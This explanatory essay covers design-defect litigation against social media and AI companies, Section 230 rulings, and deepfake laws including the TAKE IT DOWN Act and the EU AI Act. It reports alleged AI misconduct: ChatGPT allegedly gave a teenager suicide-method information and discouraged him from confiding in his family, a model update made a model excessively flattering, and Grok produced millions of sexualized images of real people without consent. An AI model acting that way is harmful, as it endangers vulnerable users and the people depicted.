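In the scam-ad cases, Meta lost its Section 230 defense only where its own software had allegedly written part of an ad. Parents, school districts and states have gotten around the law another way, by suing over how a company built its service and leaving aside, as far as possible, what anyone posted there. Plaintiffs used these design claims to win large sums from social media companies in 2026, and their lawyers now bring them over chatbots too.

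### A radio contest and a speed filter

The idea behind these suits is older than the internet, and one early defendant was a broadcaster. In 1970 KHJ, a Los Angeles rock station, had a disc jockey drive around the area and promised cash to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers racing to find him in separate cars forced another driver off the road, and that driver died. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. It rejected a First Amendment defense because the station had set up a contest that foreseeably rewarded reckless driving.

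*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) was a similar case. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car hit a tree at about 113 miles an hour. Shortly before, one of them had opened Snapchat, whose Speed Filter showed a user's speed on a photo or video. Snapchat also gave out trophies without saying how to earn them, and many young users believed that reaching 100 miles an hour would earn one. The parents of two of the victims sued for negligent design, and the Ninth Circuit let the case proceed. The court reasoned that Snap could have made a safer product without reviewing or removing any posts, so the suit did not treat it as a publisher. Snap removed the filter a few weeks later.

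The claim in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) is harder to separate from content. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died in 2021 after TikTok recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge," which dared viewers to make themselves pass out. The Third Circuit revived her mother's suit, relying on a Supreme Court decision from the previous month that treated a platform's choices in compiling a feed as the platform's own expression. It reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not cover it. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit disagreed in a suit over what Facebook had shown the man who murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston. It held that choosing and arranging other people's posts is publishing, which Section 230 protects.

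The two theories conflict. The parents in *Lemmon* argued that they were not suing over speech, while *Anderson* depends on the feed being the company's speech, which gives the company a First Amendment defense.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Later plaintiffs mostly followed *Lemmon*. In the first test case to reach a jury in California's coordinated lawsuits, a young woman known in court as K.G.M. said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and left her with depression and anxiety. According to R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, she blamed endless scrolling, autoplay videos, and recommendations chosen to hold users' attention, rather than any particular post. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

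Before the trial, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that a company could be liable for infinite scroll even if the feature led a user to harmful content (Tech Policy Press, *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google*). She then repeatedly told the jurors not to consider the content (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026).

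On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn of the dangers. It set damages at $6 million, of which Meta owed $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million (Reuters' *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids* (2026)). The jurors split ten to two on every question, according to Good Morning America (2026), and California requires nine of twelve to agree. The sum is small for either company, but more than 3,000 similar suits are pending. If each ended in the same award, the total would exceed $18 billion, though the companies will win some of those cases and settle others for less.

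Meta asked Kuhl to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Kuhl refused on June 9, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Meta and YouTube have both appealed (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

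Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) illustrates Meta's argument with an imaginary Instagram that has the same scrolling, autoplay and notifications but shows only videos of paint drying. Nobody would become addicted to it, the article argues, so the harm must come from the posts. But this shows only that the features need content people want to see. That content might do less harm if the feed had an end and notifications stopped at night, which can be tested. The thought experiment works better as an objection to the jury's task. Instagram users see the scrolling and the posts together, and jurors whom the judge has told to ignore the posts have no reliable way to work out how much harm the scrolling did.

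*Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objects that the plaintiff's lawyers avoided both Section 230 and the First Amendment by treating a service that carries speech as a defective product. Whether such a service can be treated that way will be central to the appeal.

### Two rulings that narrowed Section 230

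In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts gave plaintiffs a broader route around Section 230 than *Lemmon* had. The state had sued Meta over infinite scroll, autoplay, disappearing posts and the way Instagram times its rewards to users. The justices agreed that these features were tools for publishing, but held unanimously that a suit treats a company as a publisher only if it concerns both the spreading of information and its content. The state's claim about the features was "indifferent as to the content published," so Section 230 did not bar it. Section 230 also did not bar the claim that Meta had lied about Instagram's safety, since those statements were Meta's own.

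In Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026), Eric Goldman, the law professor who criticized the rulings on scam ads, objects that choosing a story and choosing how to present it are one decision. A newspaper editor, for example, decides whether to run a story, whether to put it on the front page and how large to make the headline. Goldman expects plaintiffs to recast every complaint about a post as a complaint about the design that promoted it. Another scholar, quoted in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, answers that Section 230 was meant to spare services the overwhelming work of checking posts, and that complying with a ban on a certain feature requires no checking.

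Goldman describes editing accurately, but the First Amendment, not Section 230, protects a newspaper's choice of front page. His comparison therefore helps Meta's constitutional defense more than its defense under the statute. The Massachusetts test also addresses his worry about recast complaints. A parent who sues because Instagram promoted a dieting video is suing over the video, so the claim would fail the part of the test about content. His warning applies more strongly to *Anderson*, because the danger in that case came from the video itself.

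The Ninth Circuit's August 10 ruling in *California v. Meta* concerned when Meta could appeal. States, school districts and individuals had sued Meta and others in federal court. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, held that Section 230 barred some of their claims and let others continue, and Meta appealed immediately. A party normally has to wait until the end of a case to appeal. One exception is for a right not to stand trial at all, which some government officials have, because that right would be lost if the appeal had to wait until after a trial.

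Meta argued that Section 230 gives it a right not to be sued, because the law provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen of the Ninth Circuit read those words as only setting state law aside. When Congress wants to spare someone from being sued, she wrote, it does so explicitly, as it did for charities that issue gift annuities. She concluded that Section 230 is a defense to liability, as the Tenth Circuit had in 2016. She did not decide whether Section 230 bars the design claims.

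The Electronic Frontier Foundation calls this result "absurd" and contrary to the statute's text, its aims and the court's own earlier rulings (EFF). Nguyen conceded that her court had sometimes written "immunity from suit," but said it had never had to decide the point. Techdirt cites the *Roommates.com* opinion's warning against leaving websites to face "death by ten thousand duck-bites," and argues that early dismissal is the main benefit of Section 230. Cope says services without Meta's money will remove users' posts to avoid being sued.

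These objections are fair but somewhat overstated. A judge can still dismiss a case at the start, and the ruling affects only companies whose request for dismissal has failed. Such a company can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early. Gonzalez Rogers refused Meta permission for one group of claims, and Meta never asked for permission on the claims in this appeal. An immediate appeal would also be expensive for a small service. The companies with most to lose are those that would have won on appeal but will settle because they cannot afford to get that far. In *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs, presents the ruling simply as a requirement to wait.

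### What courts can make a platform change

New Mexico's case, separate from the data privacy case that led to the $25 billion order, relied more on what Meta had told the public. In 2023 the state accused the company of calling its platforms safe while knowing that they helped people sexually exploit children. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million (PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026)). That part of the case resembles a false advertising claim more than a product defect claim, although the New Mexico Department of Justice also stresses Meta's conduct in "designing and maintaining its products."

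After a second trial, without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community at large. He ordered Meta to put $567 million into a fund for repairing the damage. The state also wanted him to make Meta remove infinite scroll and autoplay, but he declined. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he thought such an order could put Meta at an unreasonable disadvantage against its competitors, and that it might violate the First Amendment and Section 230 because the features have a "direct effect" on how content appears.

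Two months earlier, Kuhl had upheld damages for these same features because their effect was separate from content. A judge may be more cautious about telling a company how to present posts than about making it pay for an injury. But if thousands of juries award damages for infinite scroll, Meta will face nearly as much pressure to drop it as it would under a court order.

The states obtained design changes by agreement instead. Eight days into a federal trial, on August 26, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general for up to $17 billion over ten years. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal within hours (WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

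- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours
- no counts of likes and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that does not use personal data to choose posts

Infinite scroll is not on the list. If other platforms accept similar terms, the time limit falls to one hour and the nighttime block grows to nine hours. This condition eases Biedscheid's worry about competition. These limits are part of a court judgment, whereas the television industry's limits on commercials brought an antitrust suit because stations had agreed on them among themselves. An independent auditor will check compliance. Only the participating governments and the courts can enforce the settlement, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), but individuals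 and school districts keep their own claims.

Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* quotes Goldman's wider complaint that changes made to help some victims will hurt other communities that depend on social media and had no voice at the trial. Teenagers who rely on online friends at night are one example. A parent can lift the block, but some of these teenagers will not want to explain why they need it lifted.

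### Chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Orlando, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She said the app had drawn her son into an intense and sexualized relationship with a character from *Game of Thrones* and had no adequate protections for children. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. The companies settled in January 2026, before trial.

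In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine say that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to draft a note. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he violated its terms by getting around its safeguards, and that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT.

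Other suits concern harm to third parties. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and the widow of one victim says ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

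Florida itself sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. The states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped or failed to discourage people planning suicide or violence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes the suits and quotes the company's reply that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections." Like New Mexico, these states do not have to show that a chatbot is a defective product if they can prove that the company misled customers about it.

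### Defect, causation and duty

Private plaintiffs have a heavier burden because product liability law requires them to show that a defect in the design caused the injury. Many states call a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. Alternatives for a chatbot are easy to name, such as an age check or a rule that ends certain conversations. Since the suits began, Character.AI has barred minors from open-ended chats and OpenAI has added parental controls. Federal courts do not accept later improvements as proof of a defect, but if the company denies that a safer design was possible, a plaintiff may use them to show that it was.

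A product liability claim also requires the court to treat the chatbot as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher because product liability covers physical things, not the ideas in a book. Conway avoided this problem by treating Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed.

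Causation is hard to prove because a person acted between the chatbot's words and the death. Courts traditionally regarded suicide as the victim's own independent act, which broke the chain of causation, and they often treat a third party's crime the same way. A plaintiff can overcome this by showing that the act was foreseeable. OpenAI's flags may therefore matter a great deal to the Raines, because they are evidence that the company's systems had detected the danger. The widow in Florida has to show that the company could have foreseen a shooting.

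She also faces the general rule that nobody has a duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. In the best-known exception, the California Supreme Court held in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient threatens. An AI company has no comparable training or relationship with its users, though it may have a complete record of what they typed. If courts based a duty on that record, companies could respond by looking at fewer conversations, just as the *Prodigy* ruling gave online services a reason not to moderate.

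### The free-speech defense

Companies also argue that a chatbot's answers are speech. Courts have usually protected speakers when one member of a large audience does something terrible. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to his records. The court reasoned that Osbourne had not intended or urged any immediate act.

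Conway wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech, because the defendants had not explained why "words strung together" by a language model qualified. She did not rule that the output falls outside the First Amendment, and she let Character Technologies invoke its users' right to receive speech. In the Florida State case, the widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

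Federal judge Edward Davila in California took a similar view of social media feeds on August 5, 2026. He refused to block a state law that restricts addictive feeds for minors without a parent's consent. He called the feeds "a mirror" of users' own interests and therefore not the platforms' speech. The platforms have appealed. Crowell warns that the more original output a generative AI feature produces, the more it risks losing the protection of both Section 230 and the First Amendment.

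Even if a court treats the answers as speech, the Osbourne case is a poor match. A record is the same for every listener, while a chatbot replies to one person, who may have just described a plan to die. The closer comparison is the case of Michelle Carter, who urged her boyfriend by text and telephone to go through with his suicide. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld her manslaughter conviction in 2019 and rejected her First Amendment defense. But Carter knew what she was urging, and a plaintiff suing a chatbot company has to show that someone at the company had that kind of knowledge.

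### Writing the theory into statutes

Legislatures have begun to settle some of these questions. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm on its own. Air Canada made a similar argument to a Canadian tribunal in 2024, saying that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own mistake about a refund. The tribunal made the airline pay. Under the California law, companies can still dispute causation or foreseeability, so it would not decide a case like *Raine*.

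Another California law that took effect the same day covers chatbots designed for companionship. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and every three hours they must remind minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. A jury can apply rules like these much more easily than a general demand for reasonable design.

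Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let individuals, states and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. Developers could not use their terms of service to avoid liability. Congress has not passed it.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes furthest. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes the defect. The court may also presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of the technology. Damage can include medically recognized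 psychological harm, but not money lost to a scam ad or injury to reputation. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

### When the product writes the words

On social media, plaintiffs get past Section 230 by calling something a design defect. A chatbot company can hardly rely on Section 230 for sentences its own model composed, so in these cases the design label mainly helps plaintiffs get around the rule that a book's contents are not a product. Europe has a similar rule. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product. The preamble to the EU's new product liability directive confirms that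 information is not a product. A reader who got the same advice from a chatbot could argue that the software had malfunctioned, and the directive does not clearly settle whether the advice would count as information or as a software defect.

The Massachusetts test, which asks whether a claim is indifferent to content, sorts the usual complaints about chatbots fairly well.

| Complaint | Does it depend on what the chatbot wrote? |
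|---|---|
| No age check or parental controls | No |
| Notifications that urge a user to return | Very little |
| Conversation continued after the system flagged a danger | Partly |
| Training that makes the chatbot agree with users | Mostly |
| One harmful answer | Entirely |

The way a chatbot is trained can affect what it says, including how readily it agrees with users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model update that had made the model too flattering, and blamed the change partly on the weight it had given to users' ratings of answers. No one at the company wrote the flattering answers, but they resulted from a decision about training. A plaintiff could challenge that decision without asking a jury to judge each sentence, although the jury would still need to read the answers to decide whether they did any harm.

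A suit over one harmful answer is a suit over content, and calling it a design claim changes little. The court in *Winter* did leave some room for treating content as a product. It accepted earlier rulings that aeronautical charts are products because pilots use them as they would a compass, but it compared the mushroom book to a book about how to use one. A person who asks a chatbot for the safe dose of a medicine is using it like a compass, unlike a person who asks it to discuss a novel. Adam Raine's conversations fit neither description, and the strongest part of his parents' case is the allegation that OpenAI's software detected the danger hundreds of times without ending the conversations.

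## Sexual deepfakes: removal duties and labels for AI-generated media

A jury in a chatbot case has to decide what a safe design would have been. For sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people, lawmakers have written a narrower rule that defines which images are forbidden and gives platforms a deadline for removing them.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove such images on request.

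Both parts use the definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law. The picture must show a recognizable person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, a female nipple past puberty, sexual fluids on or from the body, or sexually explicit conduct. A moderator can recognize most of this at a glance, much as a salesperson could spot the FTC's seven impossible diet claims. A picture of someone in a bikini does not qualify, even if it is humiliating.

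Congress put the crime in the same section of communications law as Senator Exon's indecency ban, but defined it far more closely. To convict someone of knowingly publishing a fake of an adult online, prosecutors must prove that:

- a reasonable person could not tell the picture from a real one
- the person shown did not consent to its publication
- that person had not voluntarily exposed the same thing in a public or commercial setting
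- the picture is not a matter of public concern
- the publisher intended harm or caused it

If the person shown is under 18, prosecutors must instead prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. The maximum sentence is two years for a picture of an adult and three for a picture of a minor. For threatening to publish a fake, the maximum is 18 months if it shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a minor. The act does not make it a crime to create a fake and keep it private.

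The Act's criminal provisions took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains. To request removal, a victim or someone acting for her sends a signed written notice with contact details, enough information to find the picture, and a short statement that she believes in good faith that she did not consent. The platform must remove the picture as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies that it knows about.

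The removal duty is broader than the crime because it has no exception for matters of public concern and apparently covers crude fakes that would not deceive anyone. It applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry users' material, and to any that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Email and broadband providers are exempt.

Only the FTC enforces the removal duty, and the act gives victims no right to sue the platform. A failure to "reasonably comply" counts as breaking a trade rule, so the agency can seek penalties for a first violation. It can also enforce the duty against nonprofits, which are usually outside its authority.

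The act does not address whether Section 230 gives platforms a defense. A platform could argue that penalizing it for a user's picture treats it as the publisher, which Section 230 prohibits. Courts usually let a later, more specific law prevail over an earlier general one, so the argument would probably fail, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

### The FTC's first six months

In the week before the deadline, the FTC reminded technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, of their duties under the Take It Down Act (ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026)). IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* reports at least 15 recipients. On May 19, 2026, the FTC (2026) began enforcing the law and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid removal requests.

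A day later, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It said the companies had apparently failed to give victims a way to request removal and could owe civil penalties for each violation. It added that the letters were not formal findings.

These letters apply a law about hosting to companies that mainly make the pictures. A removal process does little for a woman whose classmate has downloaded the fake and sent it to friends, because the tool's website may never have shown it to anyone else.

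In September the FTC was still inviting complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). By early December it did not appear to have sued anyone under the act or published the number of complaints. The first public case under its fake-review rule came about a year and a half after that rule took effect, so this is not yet a sign of weak enforcement.

### Objections to the 48-hour rule

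The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil liberties groups opposed the removal duty before Congress passed it, pointing out that the notice system lacks the safeguards of copyright takedowns. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not penalize false notices. The person who posted the picture has no right to send a counter-notice, and the platform does not have to tell them why it removed the picture.

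Platforms also have an incentive to remove pictures without much checking. A platform that wrongly leaves a picture up risks a penalty, while the act protects one that removes a lawful picture in good faith. On a strict reading, this protection applies only when the facts made the unlawful publication "apparent," so a platform that deletes pictures without looking at them might not qualify. But Section 230 separately protects good-faith removal, so the stricter wording has little practical effect.

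Supporters reply that delay causes most of the harm, because other people copy the picture while the platform investigates. They can also argue that a mistaken removal does less harm here than in a libel case. Prodigy would have deleted accurate criticism of a dishonest brokerage, whereas the typical mistake under this act removes a nude picture. This is a good answer for most users but not for adult performers, because a rival or former partner could repeatedly report their lawful work, and a moderator cannot tell from a picture whether the person in it consented.

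Copyright's counter-notice procedure would work poorly for sexual deepfakes, because a victim would have to sue within two weeks to keep a fake nude of herself off the internet. A penalty for knowingly false notices would avoid this problem and seems unlikely to harm honest victims.

Critics also worry about selective enforcement. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, "because nobody gets treated worse than I do online." That would be difficult, because the definition of an intimate image does not cover insults or ordinary political cartoons. But the FTC chooses which platforms to pursue, and the president can now remove its commissioners at will.

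The FTC's guidance includes messaging services among those the law may cover, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. A service with end-to-end encryption cannot read its users' messages, so it may be unable to find the picture a notice describes. Critics fear that such services will weaken their encryption or scan pictures on users' phones to avoid penalties. Supporters can reply that the act does not require monitoring, and that a platform has to remove only the copies it can locate from the notice or already knows about. That reading is reasonable, but Congress exempted email and could have exempted encrypted messages too. For now, these services' duties depend on how the FTC interprets "reasonably comply."

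### Counting Grok's pictures

The removal duty was still more than four months away when X users began using Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and tell Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. Requests surged after December 31, 2025, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

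*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported two estimates of how many of the images were sexual, one by the New York Times and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that Musk had sued in 2023.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | sexualized images of women | sexualized images of anyone, including people in swimwear |
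| Share | at least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Both the Times and CCDH used AI models to classify the images, and Times reporters checked a selection by hand. CCDH's sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Times figure is safer to use because its definition is narrower and because Musk's company had taken CCDH to court, but not the Times.

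CCDH also found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, from which it estimated more than 23,000 in total. Because the estimate rests on so few images, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but the category includes swimwear, so some of the images may not be illegal. Neither count measures how many images depicted real people who had not consented, or how many would meet the American act's definition.

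On January 8, X limited Grok's image tool on its platform to paying users, which sharply cut the number of pictures. On January 14, it said nobody could use Grok's account to show real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly refused requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's separate app and website did not have these restrictions. Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

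### Host and maker

xAI made the pictures and X displayed them. The companies share an owner, but most laws treat the two activities separately.

| | X, as host | xAI, as maker |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid notice, since May 2026 | No federal duty aimed at making the image; private lawsuits |
| Britain | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal images, and remove them quickly | Age checks if the service produces pornography; data protection law |
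| European Union | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Ban on sexual deepfake tools, since December 2026; data protection law |

This division soon limited what Britain's regulator could do. Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on January 12, but announced on February 3 that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images (Ofcom, 2026). The act covers material that users share with one another or find through a search. It generally does not cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one person in private, unless the picture is pornographic, in which case the law requires only an age check. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation of the companies behind X and Grok on February 3. Since February 6, it has also been illegal in Britain to create sexual deepfakes or ask for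 them.

In October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open and had produced no finding. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts without age checks could see pornography on X, and X fixed this. Ofcom then set aside the questions about children's access to concentrate on illegal content.

The European Commission opened its case against X on January 26 and had not decided it by early December. Vergnolle, who has studied X's risk assessments under the Digital Services Act, found that none of the three annual reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item." She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is part of X's service or closely connected to it. The argument is convincing for the public Grok account, a feature available to anyone on X, but weaker for the separate app.

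American authorities did less at first. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on January 19 that Grok was still running in the US with limited government intervention, although California's attorney general had opened an investigation. Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases after X reported them, according to Techdirt's *Csam stories* (Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, 2026).

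People shown in the pictures have also sued xAI. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, was among the first to do so, in January. One complaint accuses the company of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails," and another alleges that xAI trained its model on child abuse images. In July xAI sued a user over such images, which fits Musk's position that the people who write the prompts are responsible.

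Section 230 will probably help xAI less than it helped Meta over scam ads. Under the *Roommates.com* test, immunity depends on who supplied the unlawful part of the content. When a user gives Grok a photograph of a clothed woman and asks it to undress her, the request is abusive but the photograph is lawful, and Grok supplies the nudity. Grok also posted the result from its own account. xAI can call Grok a neutral tool, as Meta called its ad software, but Grok's contribution is much easier to see.

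Removal notices could not have contained the January flood of deepfakes. A victim had to find and report each picture. The duty to remove copies covers only identical ones, but every new prompt produced a new picture. X's restrictions worked faster because they stopped pictures before anyone saw them.

### Banning the tool

The European Union now puts a duty on the makers of AI systems. Since December 2, 2026, its AI Act has banned systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, as well as systems that make child abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it intends the system to make such material, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The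 maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The safeguard test would suit a general chatbot like Grok, because its makers can say they didn't design it to undress people. But the ban covers only "intimate parts" and sexual activity, so many of January's bikini pictures would probably still fall outside it.

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. But the older law would not cover a standalone nudify app that hosts nothing, and the new one does. Either law may be difficult to enforce. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudify websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but regulators have had trouble with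 foreign websites before.

Minnesota has passed its own ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July to block it. Masnick (2026) condemns nudification apps in *Nudify stories* but thinks the law is so broad that it violates the First Amendment.

### Labels and reposting

The EU's AI Act also requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output, sexual or not, so that software can detect that it is artificial. This duty began on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The marks must be robust "as far as this is technically feasible," and standard editing tools are exempt. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover.

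The EU also requires whoever uses an AI system to visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest (IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026)). Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it, as newspapers always have.

China's rules took effect earlier, on September 1, 2025, and require more of platforms. AI services must put a visible or audible label on content that could mislead the public, and record in the file's metadata which service made it. Social platforms must check uploads for this metadata. They label a post as AI-generated if they find the metadata, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says it is, and as suspected AI-generated if they detect other signs. The rules also forbid removing or forging the labels.

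Platforms outside China have often lost or ignored such marks. In October 2025 Washington Post reporters uploaded an AI-generated video, with an industry-standard record of its origin, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers it was artificial, in a notice in the video's description. That month the publication Indicator reported posting 516 AI-generated items on several large platforms, which labeled only about 30 percent of them. Both tests came before the EU rules and did not include Chinese platforms, so they show how voluntary labeling worked but cannot show how well a legal duty would work.

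A watermark inside the image is harder to lose than attached data because it can survive a screenshot, but someone can still remove it on purpose. In 2023 Xuandong Zhao and colleagues added noise to watermarked pictures and reconstructed them with a generative model, which removed 93 to 99 percent of the marks made by one method that had resisted simpler attacks.

Even a label that stays attached does little for the person in a sexual deepfake. Everyone who saw a picture on Grok's account could tell that a machine had made it, and the women in those pictures still wanted them removed. In the United States, a prominent label might help the person who posts the fake, because the crime covers only pictures that a reasonable person could not distinguish from real ones. The removal duty does not depend on that test. China's hidden record would help a victim more, because it names the service that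 made the picture, so she could find out whom to sue.
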